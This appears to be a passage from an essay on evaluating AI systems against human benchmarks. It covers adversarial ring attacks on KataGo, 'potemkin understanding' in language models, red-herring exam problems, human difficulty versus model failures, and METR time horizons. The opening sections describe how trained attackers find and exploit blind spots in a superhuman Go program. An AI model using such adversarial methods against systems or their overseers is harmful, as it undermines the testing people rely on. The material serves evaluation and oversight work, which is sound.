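KataGo's rating depended on transitivity, which the attacker broke, but it could still be accurate for ordinary opponents without predicting games against the attacker. KataGo went on beating ordinary opponents, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it for about three years without anyone, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploiting the ring.

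The rating accurately measured average-case competence, which is how well a system does in the situations it usually meets. It gave no information about worst-case competence, which is how well the system does in the situations that suit it least.

Even an average win rate depends on which opponents the program plays. Suppose a program wins 98% of games against ordinary players and 3% against players who know the ring attack. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, the program wins 97% overall, and nobody looking at that figure will notice the weakness. If half of them know it, the program wins about 50%, although its play hasn't changed.

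Playing strength and resistance to attack can also move in opposite directions. After nine rounds of defence, KataGo resisted the original ring attack but lost 66% of its games against the earlier, undefended version, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. A buyer who chose by rating would therefore pick the undefended version, which a novice can beat with the ring attack.

The same issue arises when people use a strong program as a judge. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) checks written explanations of Go positions, taken from experienced players' reviews, against KataGo's evaluations at 2,000 visits, which it treats as correct. This is sensible for most positions. But if that version of KataGo has the blind spot, a reviewer who correctly warns that a ring is in danger could be marked wrong. Such cases are probably rare in ordinary games, but they would be much more common if someone chose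 the positions to mislead the judge.

### Testing against someone who searches for failures

If a program loses none of 1,000 games against typical opponents, a tester can be 95% confident that it loses fewer than about 0.3% of games against them. That result doesn't show how often the program would lose to an opponent who has searched for a weakness. KataGo had a superhuman rating but lost 97% of its games against an opponent of this kind.

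This matters if someone would gain from making the system fail. A Go program that helps club players review their games only needs to play well on average. When people would gain from a system's failures, testers need to attack it themselves and report how much effort the attack took. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness by the computing power needed to train a successful attacker. Any such measurement is only an upper limit on the power required, because someone else may find an attack that needs less.

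A repaired system needs to be tested with new attacks, because the failure of old ones can be misleading. Against the May 2024 version of KataGo, the ring attack from the previous round of testing won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits, but a newly trained attacker won 75%. Three versions of KataGo also seemed much more robust than the others during the nine rounds, but the attacker from the last round beat all of them, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck.

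Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attacker also had advantages that real opponents may lack, including a fixed target and unlimited practice against it. But once the attack was known, Pelrine needed much less practice to use it.

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, still defined by comparison with people, called human robustness. A system meets it if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do substantially better, without the benefit of hindsight. None of the defended programs qualifies, since amateurs can fend off these attacks virtually every time. An overseer can therefore be useful even with a much lower Elo rating than the machine. But the definition assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, and a real overseer would have to work that out during the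 game. A novice who overruled KataGo at every disagreement would save the ring of stones under attack but lose most games in other ways.

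## Examinations: when a test made for people is valid for machines

A Go rating summarises a long record of games, but an exam has only a few dozen or a few hundred questions. Licensing boards rely on such small samples to test doctors and lawyers. Whether developers can rely on the same exams to test language models depends on why a small sample is enough for people.

### The keystone argument

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a formal answer. To be certain that a student knows what a haiku is, an examiner would have to ask her about every possible poem. In practice a few questions are enough, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question will reveal it.

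The argument runs as follows.

1. An interpretation of a concept is a rule, *f*, that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct.
2. People hold only some of the possible interpretations. Call this set *F*ₕ. It contains *f\** and every misunderstanding that people actually have.
3. A keystone is a set of questions, with none to spare, that a person can answer correctly throughout only by holding *f\**. Anyone who passes it therefore understands the concept.
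4. Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, *F*ₗ. If *F*ₗ is the same as *F*ₕ, the keystone works for models too.
5. If models can misunderstand in other ways, a model may pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

Suppose people have only two mistaken beliefs about haiku: that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and that any three-line poem qualifies. The table shows which poems each test taker would accept.

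| Test taker | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands haiku | Yes | No | No |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothetical model | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone on its own because both of the mistaken people accept it. The model passes by rejecting it, but then wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem.

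If people have *m* possible misunderstandings, *m* questions are always enough to catch them all, since each misunderstanding gives a wrong answer to at least one question. But there are about a million ways to answer yes or no about 20 poems. If a test taker might give any of them, the examiner has to ask about all 20.

Step 4 is stronger than it needs to be. An exam is valid for a model as long as every misunderstanding the model could have would make it get at least one question wrong. A model that accepted only the 5-8-5 and 4-4-4 poems would be wrong in a way that neither person is, but it would still fail. Showing that an exam is invalid for models therefore requires showing that they make strange mistakes that the exam doesn't detect.

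### Explaining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues illustrate this with the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. OpenAI's GPT-4o explained the scheme clearly and correctly, but when asked to write text that followed it, the model chose words that don't rhyme. Its answer to a further question suggested that it could recognise that they didn't rhyme.

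They argue that no human would give this combination of answers. Plenty of people can explain a rhyme scheme and still write bad verse, so the last answer is the odd part. A person who can hear that two words don't rhyme would normally replace one of them before handing in the poem. But that person can reread a draft, whereas GPT-4o writes its answer from beginning to end without one. Its failure may come from how it has to write rather than from misunderstanding rhyme.

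One example can't settle this, so the first experiment tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. It covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025 and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definition served as the keystone, and the models gave a correct one 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly in three kinds of task:

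- classify examples as fitting the concept or not
- write an example that met certain constraints, such as a game in which only one player has a dominant strategy
- edit an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

A model that fails these tasks may have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or no settled idea. To find out which, the researchers measured incoherence. They had nine models write five true and five false examples of every concept, then asked each model, in separate queries, whether its own examples fitted the concept.

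The second experiment needed no human markers. It began with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers in a separate query. It also had to write and grade a subtly wrong version of each answer, which would expose a model that approves everything.

One of Anthropic's Claude models, for example, correctly identified two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they are third cousins. But when it graded this answer, it marked it incorrect.

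The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model failed. The last two columns are the incoherence measure and the second experiment.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Contradicts its own example | Misgrades its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 | 43 |
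| Llama 3.3 | 29 | 43 | 36 | 10 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 | 7 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 | 25 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 | 41 |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8 | 33 |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 2 | 33 |
| All | 28 | 40 | 40 | 11 | 31 |

Incoherence explains some of the failures, but probably not most of them. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted its own examples, yet it failed half of the editing tasks. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. This is also a problem for the formal argument, which assumes that an interpretation gives each piece of text one verdict, because GPT-4o's verdict could depend on whether it was writing the text or judging it.

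### Objections to the experiments

Mancoridis and colleagues report higher figures than these for three of the five measures because they double the error rate where random guessing would be right half the time. A score of 1 on those measures means the model did no better than chance. Their rate for classifying is 0.55, although the models got only about 28% of the examples wrong. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the doubled rate estimates the share of questions on which it guesses. An overseer who wants to know how many answers will be wrong needs the undoubled rate. The rates for writing and editing were not doubled, so halving them would understate the failures.

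A more serious objection is that students also memorize definitions without being able to use them. If so, *F*ₕ includes people who can recite the definition but get the examples wrong, and the definition isn't a keystone even for humans. The framework still works, because an examiner can add questions that require students to apply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a similar test, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and then looked at ten further classifications. Models that passed the longer test did only slightly better on the new questions.

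That result counts against the idea that the exam was merely too short. It can't show that models differ from students, because no students took the test. The claim that people who understand a concept wouldn't make these errors rests on the researchers' judgement and on examples they picked to illustrate it. Testing students who had all defined the concepts correctly would provide the missing comparison. The models' 28% error rate would be strong evidence for the keystone argument if those students misclassified 5% of the examples, but if they misclassified 25%, the models would differ little from them.

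*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) describes what a good comparison requires. It praises studies that recruited many participants, gave people and machines the same trials, tried out the materials on a separate group first, and controlled for memorisation.

Some of the tasks also test more than understanding of the concept. In one game theory task, a model had to fill a three-by-three payoff table so that it had a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without using any number twice. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could still fail this task through an arithmetic mistake. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, while no model failed more than 27% of those on psychological biases.

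On the classification task, six of the seven models did worst on psychological biases. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged 41% of these but only 9% of the game theory examples, which have definite right answers. Some of its "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

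Mancoridis and colleagues describe the result of the second experiment as a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason correctly that a model that rejects its own answer was wrong either when it answered or when it graded, but not every mistake is a misunderstanding of the concept. The grading instructions required the model to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so a careless step in a sound answer would count as a misunderstanding. The experiment is better evidence that models are unreliable judges of their own work.

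The experiments show that, for these models, defining a concept correctly was a poor predictor of using it correctly. The experiments don't show how much people differ from the models in this respect, and the percentages come from models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

### When a failure is misleading

The keystone argument is a reason not to give a model too much credit for passing a test. Other researchers worry about giving a model too little credit when it fails for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

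In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines. Each has limits on its performance that can hide its competence. A machine-vision system may have to pick from a fixed list of labels, while a person can say that an image looks like nothing in particular. Firestone proposed giving both the same limits. He and a colleague had shown people images that fool machines and made them choose among labels the machine could use. People could often guess which label the machine gave, so part of what looked like a difference in kind came from the instructions.

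Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, found that studies of nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another, had tested people and language models under unequal conditions. The people had received training on the task, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people had.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call such mistakes anthropocentric bias and distinguish two forms. One is to treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, ignoring obstacles such as a confusing format or a limit on the length of the answer. The other is to dismiss an ability because the model doesn't exercise it as people do, such as denying that a program can add because it uses an unfamiliar method.

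Research on machine vision may contain a case of the second form. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) show how a human reference point can distort the interpretation of results. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary.

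The first form of bias is a problem for the keystone experiments. GPT-4o might have rhymed correctly if it had been able to write a draft, and the models with the payoff tables might have done better with a calculator. The second form is less of a problem, because a wrong classification is wrong however the model arrived at it and whether or not a human would have made the same mistake. But the second form is a reason to question the word "illusion", which Mancoridis and colleagues use for the understanding of a model that passes, since the model might really understand part of a concept in an unfamiliar way.

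How much weight an overseer should give a model's failure on a test depends on the decision. A company about to let a model grade insurance claims should take its failures at face value, as long as the test conditions match those at work. The model's mistakes will affect customers even if a better prompt could have prevented them. But when testers want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, a failure under bad conditions is weak evidence of safety, because somebody else may find a better prompt.

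### An economics exam with irrelevant details

A newer experiment avoids some of these difficulties by comparing each model with itself. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 60 graduate microeconomics problems to 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each problem came in two versions with the same correct answer. One version had a red herring, an irrelevant passage of about 37 words that looked as if it mattered. Akimitsu tested each version with and without a request for an explanation, and repeated everything five times.

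The models answered 58.7% of the plain problems correctly, and the best model answered 83.4%. The red herring reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, about a fifth of its original level. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the exception improved by only 0.2 points. Models that reason at length before answering were more accurate overall, but they lost nearly as much (11.4 points) as models without a reasoning mode (13.9 points).

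A model's score on the plain exam didn't predict how many points it would lose when the same problems included a few irrelevant sentences. Among the strongest models, the loss ranged from 2 to 23 points, so two models that both score 80% on the plain problems could score 78% and 57% on the altered ones.

Another language model graded most of the answers, which could be a weakness, but a second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample, and the loss was even larger on the answers that a fixed rule could mark. The effect is probably real, although it comes from a single preprint and one branch of economics.

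The "more confident" part of the title has less support. When Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10, they rated the versions with a red herring only 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. The red herring also lowered accuracy most on problems the models had rated as easy. But the models never solved many of the problems they rated as hard, so the red herring could not lower their accuracy on those. The pattern is weaker when those problems are excluded.

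The experiment had no human participants either. Irrelevant details distract students too, and nobody knows whether economics students would lose 2 points or 20 on these problems, so the result doesn't establish a difference in kind between models and people. It does show that current models do worse on problems with irrelevant details than their scores on problems without them suggest, and a client's file usually contains such details.

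### What an exam result can justify

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model which answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions correctly should do about as well on other questions from the same source. A company that wants a program to help students practise for that exam needs little evidence of accuracy beyond that score. A hospital that wants a program to summarise patients' records can't rely on the score in the same way, because the exam doesn't test that task.

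Even for people, an exam is only one requirement. A medical graduate who passes a licensing exam usually then works under senior doctors, who see how she handles patients. The exam can be short partly because examiners know how people learn, and partly because others will supervise the graduate's work. A developer who cites a model's score on the same exam as grounds for deployment lacks both comparable knowledge of how the model learns and comparable supervision of its work.

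The alternative is to test the system on the work itself. If it handles 300 randomly chosen cases without an error, its error rate on that work is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the Go programs. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about how the system misunderstands things, but it holds only while the mix of cases stays the same and nobody chooses cases to make the system fail.

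Testers can then make the cases harder in ways that shouldn't change the answer. They can easily copy Akimitsu's method by adding a plausible but irrelevant paragraph to each of a set of cases with known answers and counting how many of the model's answers change. They could also ask for a definition in one query and an application in another, since a model that can explain a company's refund policy may still misapply it.

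Reviewers need testing as well. When Akimitsu asked for explanations on problems with a red herring, 51% of the final answers were wrong, but only 15% failed to follow from the reasoning given. A reviewer who rejected only those answers would have caught at most 30% of the errors, because the other wrong answers followed from their reasoning. Akimitsu concludes that errors have to be detected with something outside the response, such as a verified answer or an independent solver.

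Having the model check its own work is a poor substitute for that independent solver. Contradictions in a model's answers are a useful warning, but DeepSeek-R1 made many mistakes even though it nearly always agreed with itself.

The altered cases can also supply the planted errors for validating oversight. The model's wrong answers to these cases come with the arguments it wrote for them, which a colleague inventing errors would find hard to imitate.

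## Easy questions: whether people can tell where a model will fail

A reviewer who can't check every answer has to guess where the mistakes are. With human work, the usual guess is the hard cases, since people rarely get easy things wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested whether that guess works for language models.

The study used 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. Some were "raw" models, which only continue a text. Others had further training to follow instructions or satisfy human raters. Much stronger models have since replaced them all, so the failure rates are out of date. The method is still useful because it measures how hard a question looks to people, and reviewers have little other information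 to rely on.

### Measuring how hard a question looks

For each of five sets of questions, Zhou and colleagues looked for a feature that makes questions harder for people, such as the number of letters in an anagram. In their first human study, they asked participants how difficult they expected questions to be. They kept the features that best matched those expectations and converted them to a scale from 0 to 100. A difficulty of 35 means people expect the average person to fail about 35% of the time.

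| Set | What makes a question harder | An easier example | A harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | More digits to carry | 24427 + 7120 (35) | A 22-digit number plus a 20-digit one (99) |
| Anagrams | More letters | Unscramble "efe" (18) | Unscramble 16 letters (97) |
| Geography | A less well-known city | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) | The same for Akil, within 39 km (nearly 100) |
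| Science | People's own ratings | What light shining through a diamond can do (37) | Missing reagents in a chemical reaction (nearly 100) |
| Text changes | Longer texts and bigger changes | Find the domain in an email address (39) | Sort a patient's drugs from a long medical history (65) |

This scale's reference population is a group of online participants, most of them not experts. They expected people to fail almost every question in some sets. Even the question about Toronto has a difficulty of 92, so the geography set probably contains hardly any questions that people would call easy.

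The researchers asked the models every question in 15 different wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer doesn't attempt the question, and might be a refusal, an excuse or text that makes no sense as an answer.

### Success falls with difficulty, but easy questions aren't safe

The models gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high for every combination of model family and task except BLOOM on addition. People's expectations therefore help predict where a model will fail.

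But the models also failed on very easy questions. No LLaMA model got even 60% right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. It came close to an error-free range only in science, where its results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Some of these failures may come from the difficulty scale. The easiest level holds only the easiest questions in each set, and in geography those are still very hard. The number of letters is a rough measure of an anagram's difficulty, because a short word can be obscure. These objections don't apply to "Add 3913 and 92", which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of a simple prompt that a model can fail even though it can add 50-digit numbers. The same model may succeed when given "3913 + 92 =".

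Difficulty concordance is how closely a machine's failures follow the difficulty that people expect or experience. Zhou and colleagues measure it by how closely a model's success resembles a step, where the model gets everything right up to some difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. This is stricter than correlation, because a model whose success falls steadily from 95% on the easiest questions to 70% on the hardest has a perfect rank correlation between difficulty and success, but no step.

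The difference matters to an overseer with limited time. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. The overseer checks only the hard and very hard questions. Assume for now that they recognise every wrong answer they check.

| Expected difficulty | Questions | Errors by model A | Errors by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 400 | 0 | 20 |
| Easy | 300 | 0 | 27 |
| Medium | 150 | 6 | 18 |
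| Hard | 100 | 54 | 20 |
| Very hard | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the overseer finds | | 94 | 35 |

Both models fail more often as questions get harder, but only model A's failure rate has anything like a sudden jump. The overseer misses 65 of model B's errors, 47 of them on questions that looked easy or very easy.

Checking the hard questions is still a sensible use of time, even with model B, because a random check of 150 questions would find only about 15 errors. But it would be a mistake to assume that the unchecked answers are fine. If the overseer also checks just 50 random answers from the two easiest levels, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

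Zhou and colleagues found that models with further training were correct more often than raw models but had lower difficulty concordance. A model can therefore have lower concordance than its predecessor and still be better at the task. Early models were useless for addition, but they failed at it so obviously that people could predict the failures, and nobody used the models for it.

### Safe operating ranges

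A safe operating range is a range of difficulty in which few wrong answers get past both the model and the person checking it. The share that gets through is

share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that the checker accepts

A range can therefore be safe even if the model often fails. If 20% of its answers are wrong and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 20, then 1% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. If only 5% are wrong but the checker accepts 40% of those, the figure is 2%.

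A range of very hard questions could also be safe because the model declines to answer them, but newer models declined less and less often. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, an old model answers 30 correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 38 wrong. The successor is twice as accurate but also gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in all three families, most strongly in GPT. Avoidance also didn't rise reliably with difficulty, as it would if models declined the questions they couldn't answer.

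Much of the old models' avoidance, however, was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it wasn't a sign of caution. Such text was still safer for a reviewer than a plausible mistake, because nobody would act on it.

### Whether people notice wrong answers

The second human study tested the other half of the formula. Participants saw questions with the models' outputs and marked each output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was accepting a wrong answer as correct.

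Participants overlooked the models' errors rarely enough for a safe operating range only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Zhou and colleagues found no such range for geography, science or text changes, because the models still made errors on easy questions and people didn't catch enough of those errors.

The likely reason is how much work it takes to check an answer. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, even if they couldn't have solved it. A reviewer checks an addition by redoing it, which is quick for short numbers and tedious for long ones. A person who doesn't know the towns around Akil can't tell whether the model has named the largest.

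People could recognise when a question was hard and should have trusted the answer less, but they didn't reject more answers as difficulty rose.

According to Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers. The figure doesn't separate wrong answers accepted from right answers rejected, so it shows only roughly how often people miss errors. If the overseer in the worked example accepted 40% of wrong answers, checking model B's hard questions would catch 21 of the model's 100 errors instead of 35.

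In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes that user supervision is not the solution. The experiment supports this for ordinary users judging answers on subjects they don't know. It is weaker evidence about professional reviewers, because most participants weren't experts, and a geographer with a map would catch more of the wrong cities.

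The anagram result also suggests that developers can improve supervision by making answers easier to check. A model that names the largest city within 39 km of Akil could list the other candidates with their distances and populations. A reviewer could then look up two or three figures instead of searching from scratch.

### Newer comparisons with human difficulty

After the experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected examples from four more models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering. It unscrambled the 19 letters of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures on easy questions, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

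The *New York Times* puzzle Spelling Bee provides better numbers. Players get seven letters and try to make as many words as possible, all containing one particular letter. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles. They gave the same puzzles to Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, in 39 configurations with different model sizes and amounts of reasoning.

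Models tended to miss the same words that people missed, but the rank correlation was only 0.28 to 0.42. Some words were easy for people and very hard for models. On average, 91% of players found "data", but only 6% of model attempts did. "Papa" and "ammo" had similar results. Tuck and Verma suspect that the models favour typical letter patterns and so miss valid words with unusual ones, but they haven't tested this explanation.

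Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, which found less than a quarter of the words even at their best, so their weakness could explain much of the 94% miss rate, but not all of it. "Data" was a valid answer in five puzzles, so the 39 configurations had 195 chances to find it and succeeded about 12 times. Even if all 12 successes came from the nine Claude and GPT configurations, those nine still missed the word in about three-quarters of their 45 attempts.

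The comparison has two other weaknesses. Players could use hints, such as a list of the first two letters of the answers, so the figures may understate how hard the words are for unaided people. Missing a word is also a different kind of failure from making a false statement. None of the models used a forbidden letter in its final answers, so a reviewer who checked only the words listed would have found the list fairly good.

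Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found an even weaker match between human difficulty and model performance in marking children's short written answers, a job that schools would like to automate. He combined 890 results from earlier studies of language models on the same ten exam questions. He measured how hard each question was to mark by how much human markers agreed.

Questions that people marked consistently were no easier for the models to mark, and some of the easiest for people were among the hardest for the models. Reading questions were harder for the models than science questions. If a school used a model to mark the questions its own staff find easy to mark, it might therefore be giving the model questions that it marks poorly.

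The finding of no relationship is uncertain because it is based on only ten questions. Hardy's most cautious estimate of the effect was zero, but the range around it was wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Human markers may also disagree because the marking rules are vague, rather than because the answer is hard to understand.

These results differ partly because they cover different ranges of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues compared questions across a huge range, from three-letter anagrams to 20-letter ones, and found strong correlations. The correlation was modest for the Spelling Bee words, which are all within reach of ordinary players. Human difficulty probably separates trivial questions from nearly impossible ones quite well, but is less useful for ranking questions within a single job. A profile of separate abilities might rank those better than one difficulty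 score.

### Asking a model how hard a question is

Few organisations have ratings from thousands of people for the questions they give to a model, so they might ask another model for the ratings instead. Li and colleagues also tested this approach in their December 2025 study of exam questions. They showed each of 21 models the questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult students would find each question.

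The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the difficulties real students experienced. The average was 0.13 for medical questions and 0.41 for SAT mathematics. More capable models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 across the four exams, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The advanced models also tended to overestimate the students.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, since they agreed with each other more than with the students. Li and colleagues got somewhat better results by asking the same model to imagine weak, average and strong students in turn and averaging its estimates, which raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. They attribute the gain to averaging out noise, because the models couldn't really imitate a weak student. Models told to answer as a weak student usually scored within one percentage point of their normal result.

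A related proposal is to have the model judge how hard a question is. José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the 2024 study, suggests in Futurism that developers set a threshold of difficulty beyond which a chatbot says it doesn't know. This would restore a safe range among hard questions, provided that the model can recognise the ones it will get wrong.

Li and colleagues tested for this ability by comparing each model's difficulty ratings with its own mistakes. Given one question it got wrong and one it got right, a model rated the first as harder 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. Withholding answers to questions rated above a set difficulty would therefore block many correct answers and let through many wrong ones.

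Li and colleagues' term for this, "metacognitive blindness", is too strong, because they asked the models to rate difficulty for students, with the correct answer in view. A model might do better if asked how confident it was in its own answer. The result is a reason not to use estimates of student difficulty as a warning system, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold proposal would work.

### Errors that change from run to run

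So far, we have treated each question as one that a model gets either right or wrong. But many chatbots include some randomness, so the same question can get a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Zhou and colleagues set this randomness to zero, so their results depend on how a question is worded, but we can learn little from them about repeated attempts.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the variation by putting each question to a model at least 30 times. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will mostly fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. To find out, they split a model's error into two parts:

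error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when a model always makes the same mistakes, to 1, when its mistakes follow no pattern.

The calculation is simplest for a test that a model either passes or fails, which is how Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks. If the model passes with probability *p*, then

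- error = 1 − *p*
- bias² = (1 − *p*)²
- variance = *p*(1 − *p*).

A model that always passes eight of ten such tests and always fails the other two has a total error of 2 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that passes each of the ten tests 80% of the time also has a total error of 2, but its variance is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so its error-incoherence is 0.8.

Both models score 80%, but they need different oversight. A tester can find the first model's two weak points in advance and avoid using it on those tasks. Running it again doesn't help, because it repeats the same error, but a different model might reveal the error if it doesn't share the weakness. The second model has no weak points to find, but running it again exposes most of its errors, because whenever it fails, a second run has an 80% chance of succeeding and the overseer can see that the two answers disagree.

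In the experiments, which used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But even on the same question, runs with more reasoning than usual were much less consistent than shorter runs, although about equally accurate. Hägele and colleagues could reduce the inconsistency by combining several answers, but they note that this may be impractical when an agent takes actions it can't undo.

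Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent, and perhaps less so, though that trend was noisy. If this applies to other models, repeating a question will work well for catching errors on hard questions but poorly on easy ones, where testers will have to look for fixed weak points in advance.

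Hägele and colleagues, however, sorted questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, rather than asking people which were easy. The word "data" in a Spelling Bee puzzle could count as hard on that scale, so the experiment can't show how consistent models are on questions that look easy to a human reviewer.

Variation also makes it harder to prove that an easy question is safe. If a model fails a question one time in 20, it will still pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time.

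### Easy failures in 2026

These comparisons with human difficulty include no models newer than 2025, so they can't show how often the best models of 2026 fail at easy questions. Such failures had already become rare on ordinary exams. Li and colleagues found almost no easy questions that most of their models failed, and GPT-5 answered between 92% and 98% of all questions correctly on each of the four exams. The clearest recent failures are in unusual tasks such as word puzzles.

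Akimitsu's economics experiment included models from 2026, but it used graduate-level problems and the models rated how hard the problems were, so it is only indirect evidence about questions that look easy to people.

A model can make fewer errors while just as many get past its users. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes convincing mistakes that users miss, and warns that people might stop checking once AI is accurate often enough. By the formula for a safe range, if 5% of the answers to easy questions are wrong and a reviewer accepts a tenth of the wrong ones, 0.5% of the answers are errors that get through. The same share gets through if a better model gets only 0.5% wrong but the reviewer no longer checks easy answers.

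An organisation that tests its reviewers with planted errors should put some of those errors among the easy questions and report the catch rates for easy and hard questions separately.

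## Working time: the length of task that AI agents complete

People also judge how hard a job is by how long it would take them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures AI agents this way. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs and edit files over many steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

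### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the file most likely to contain a password, takes a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

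1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records their times. A task's length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average.
2. Each agent attempts each task several times. A program scores the attempts, and METR converts the scores into passes and failures, with the pass mark set to represent human performance.
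3. METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its success rate to the logarithm of *t*.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This formula is nearly the Rasch model, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But the Rasch model estimates difficulty from the test takers' answers, while METR bases it on how long people take to do the task. METR's method therefore assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents.

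Across tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours, the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success.

### Whose hours these are

METR hired professionals with about five years of experience on average to do most of the longer tasks. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises this as a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total, but there were only five or six per task.

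People succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and METR leaves out the failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. If the people who gave up would have needed more time than those who succeeded, METR's estimates are too short.

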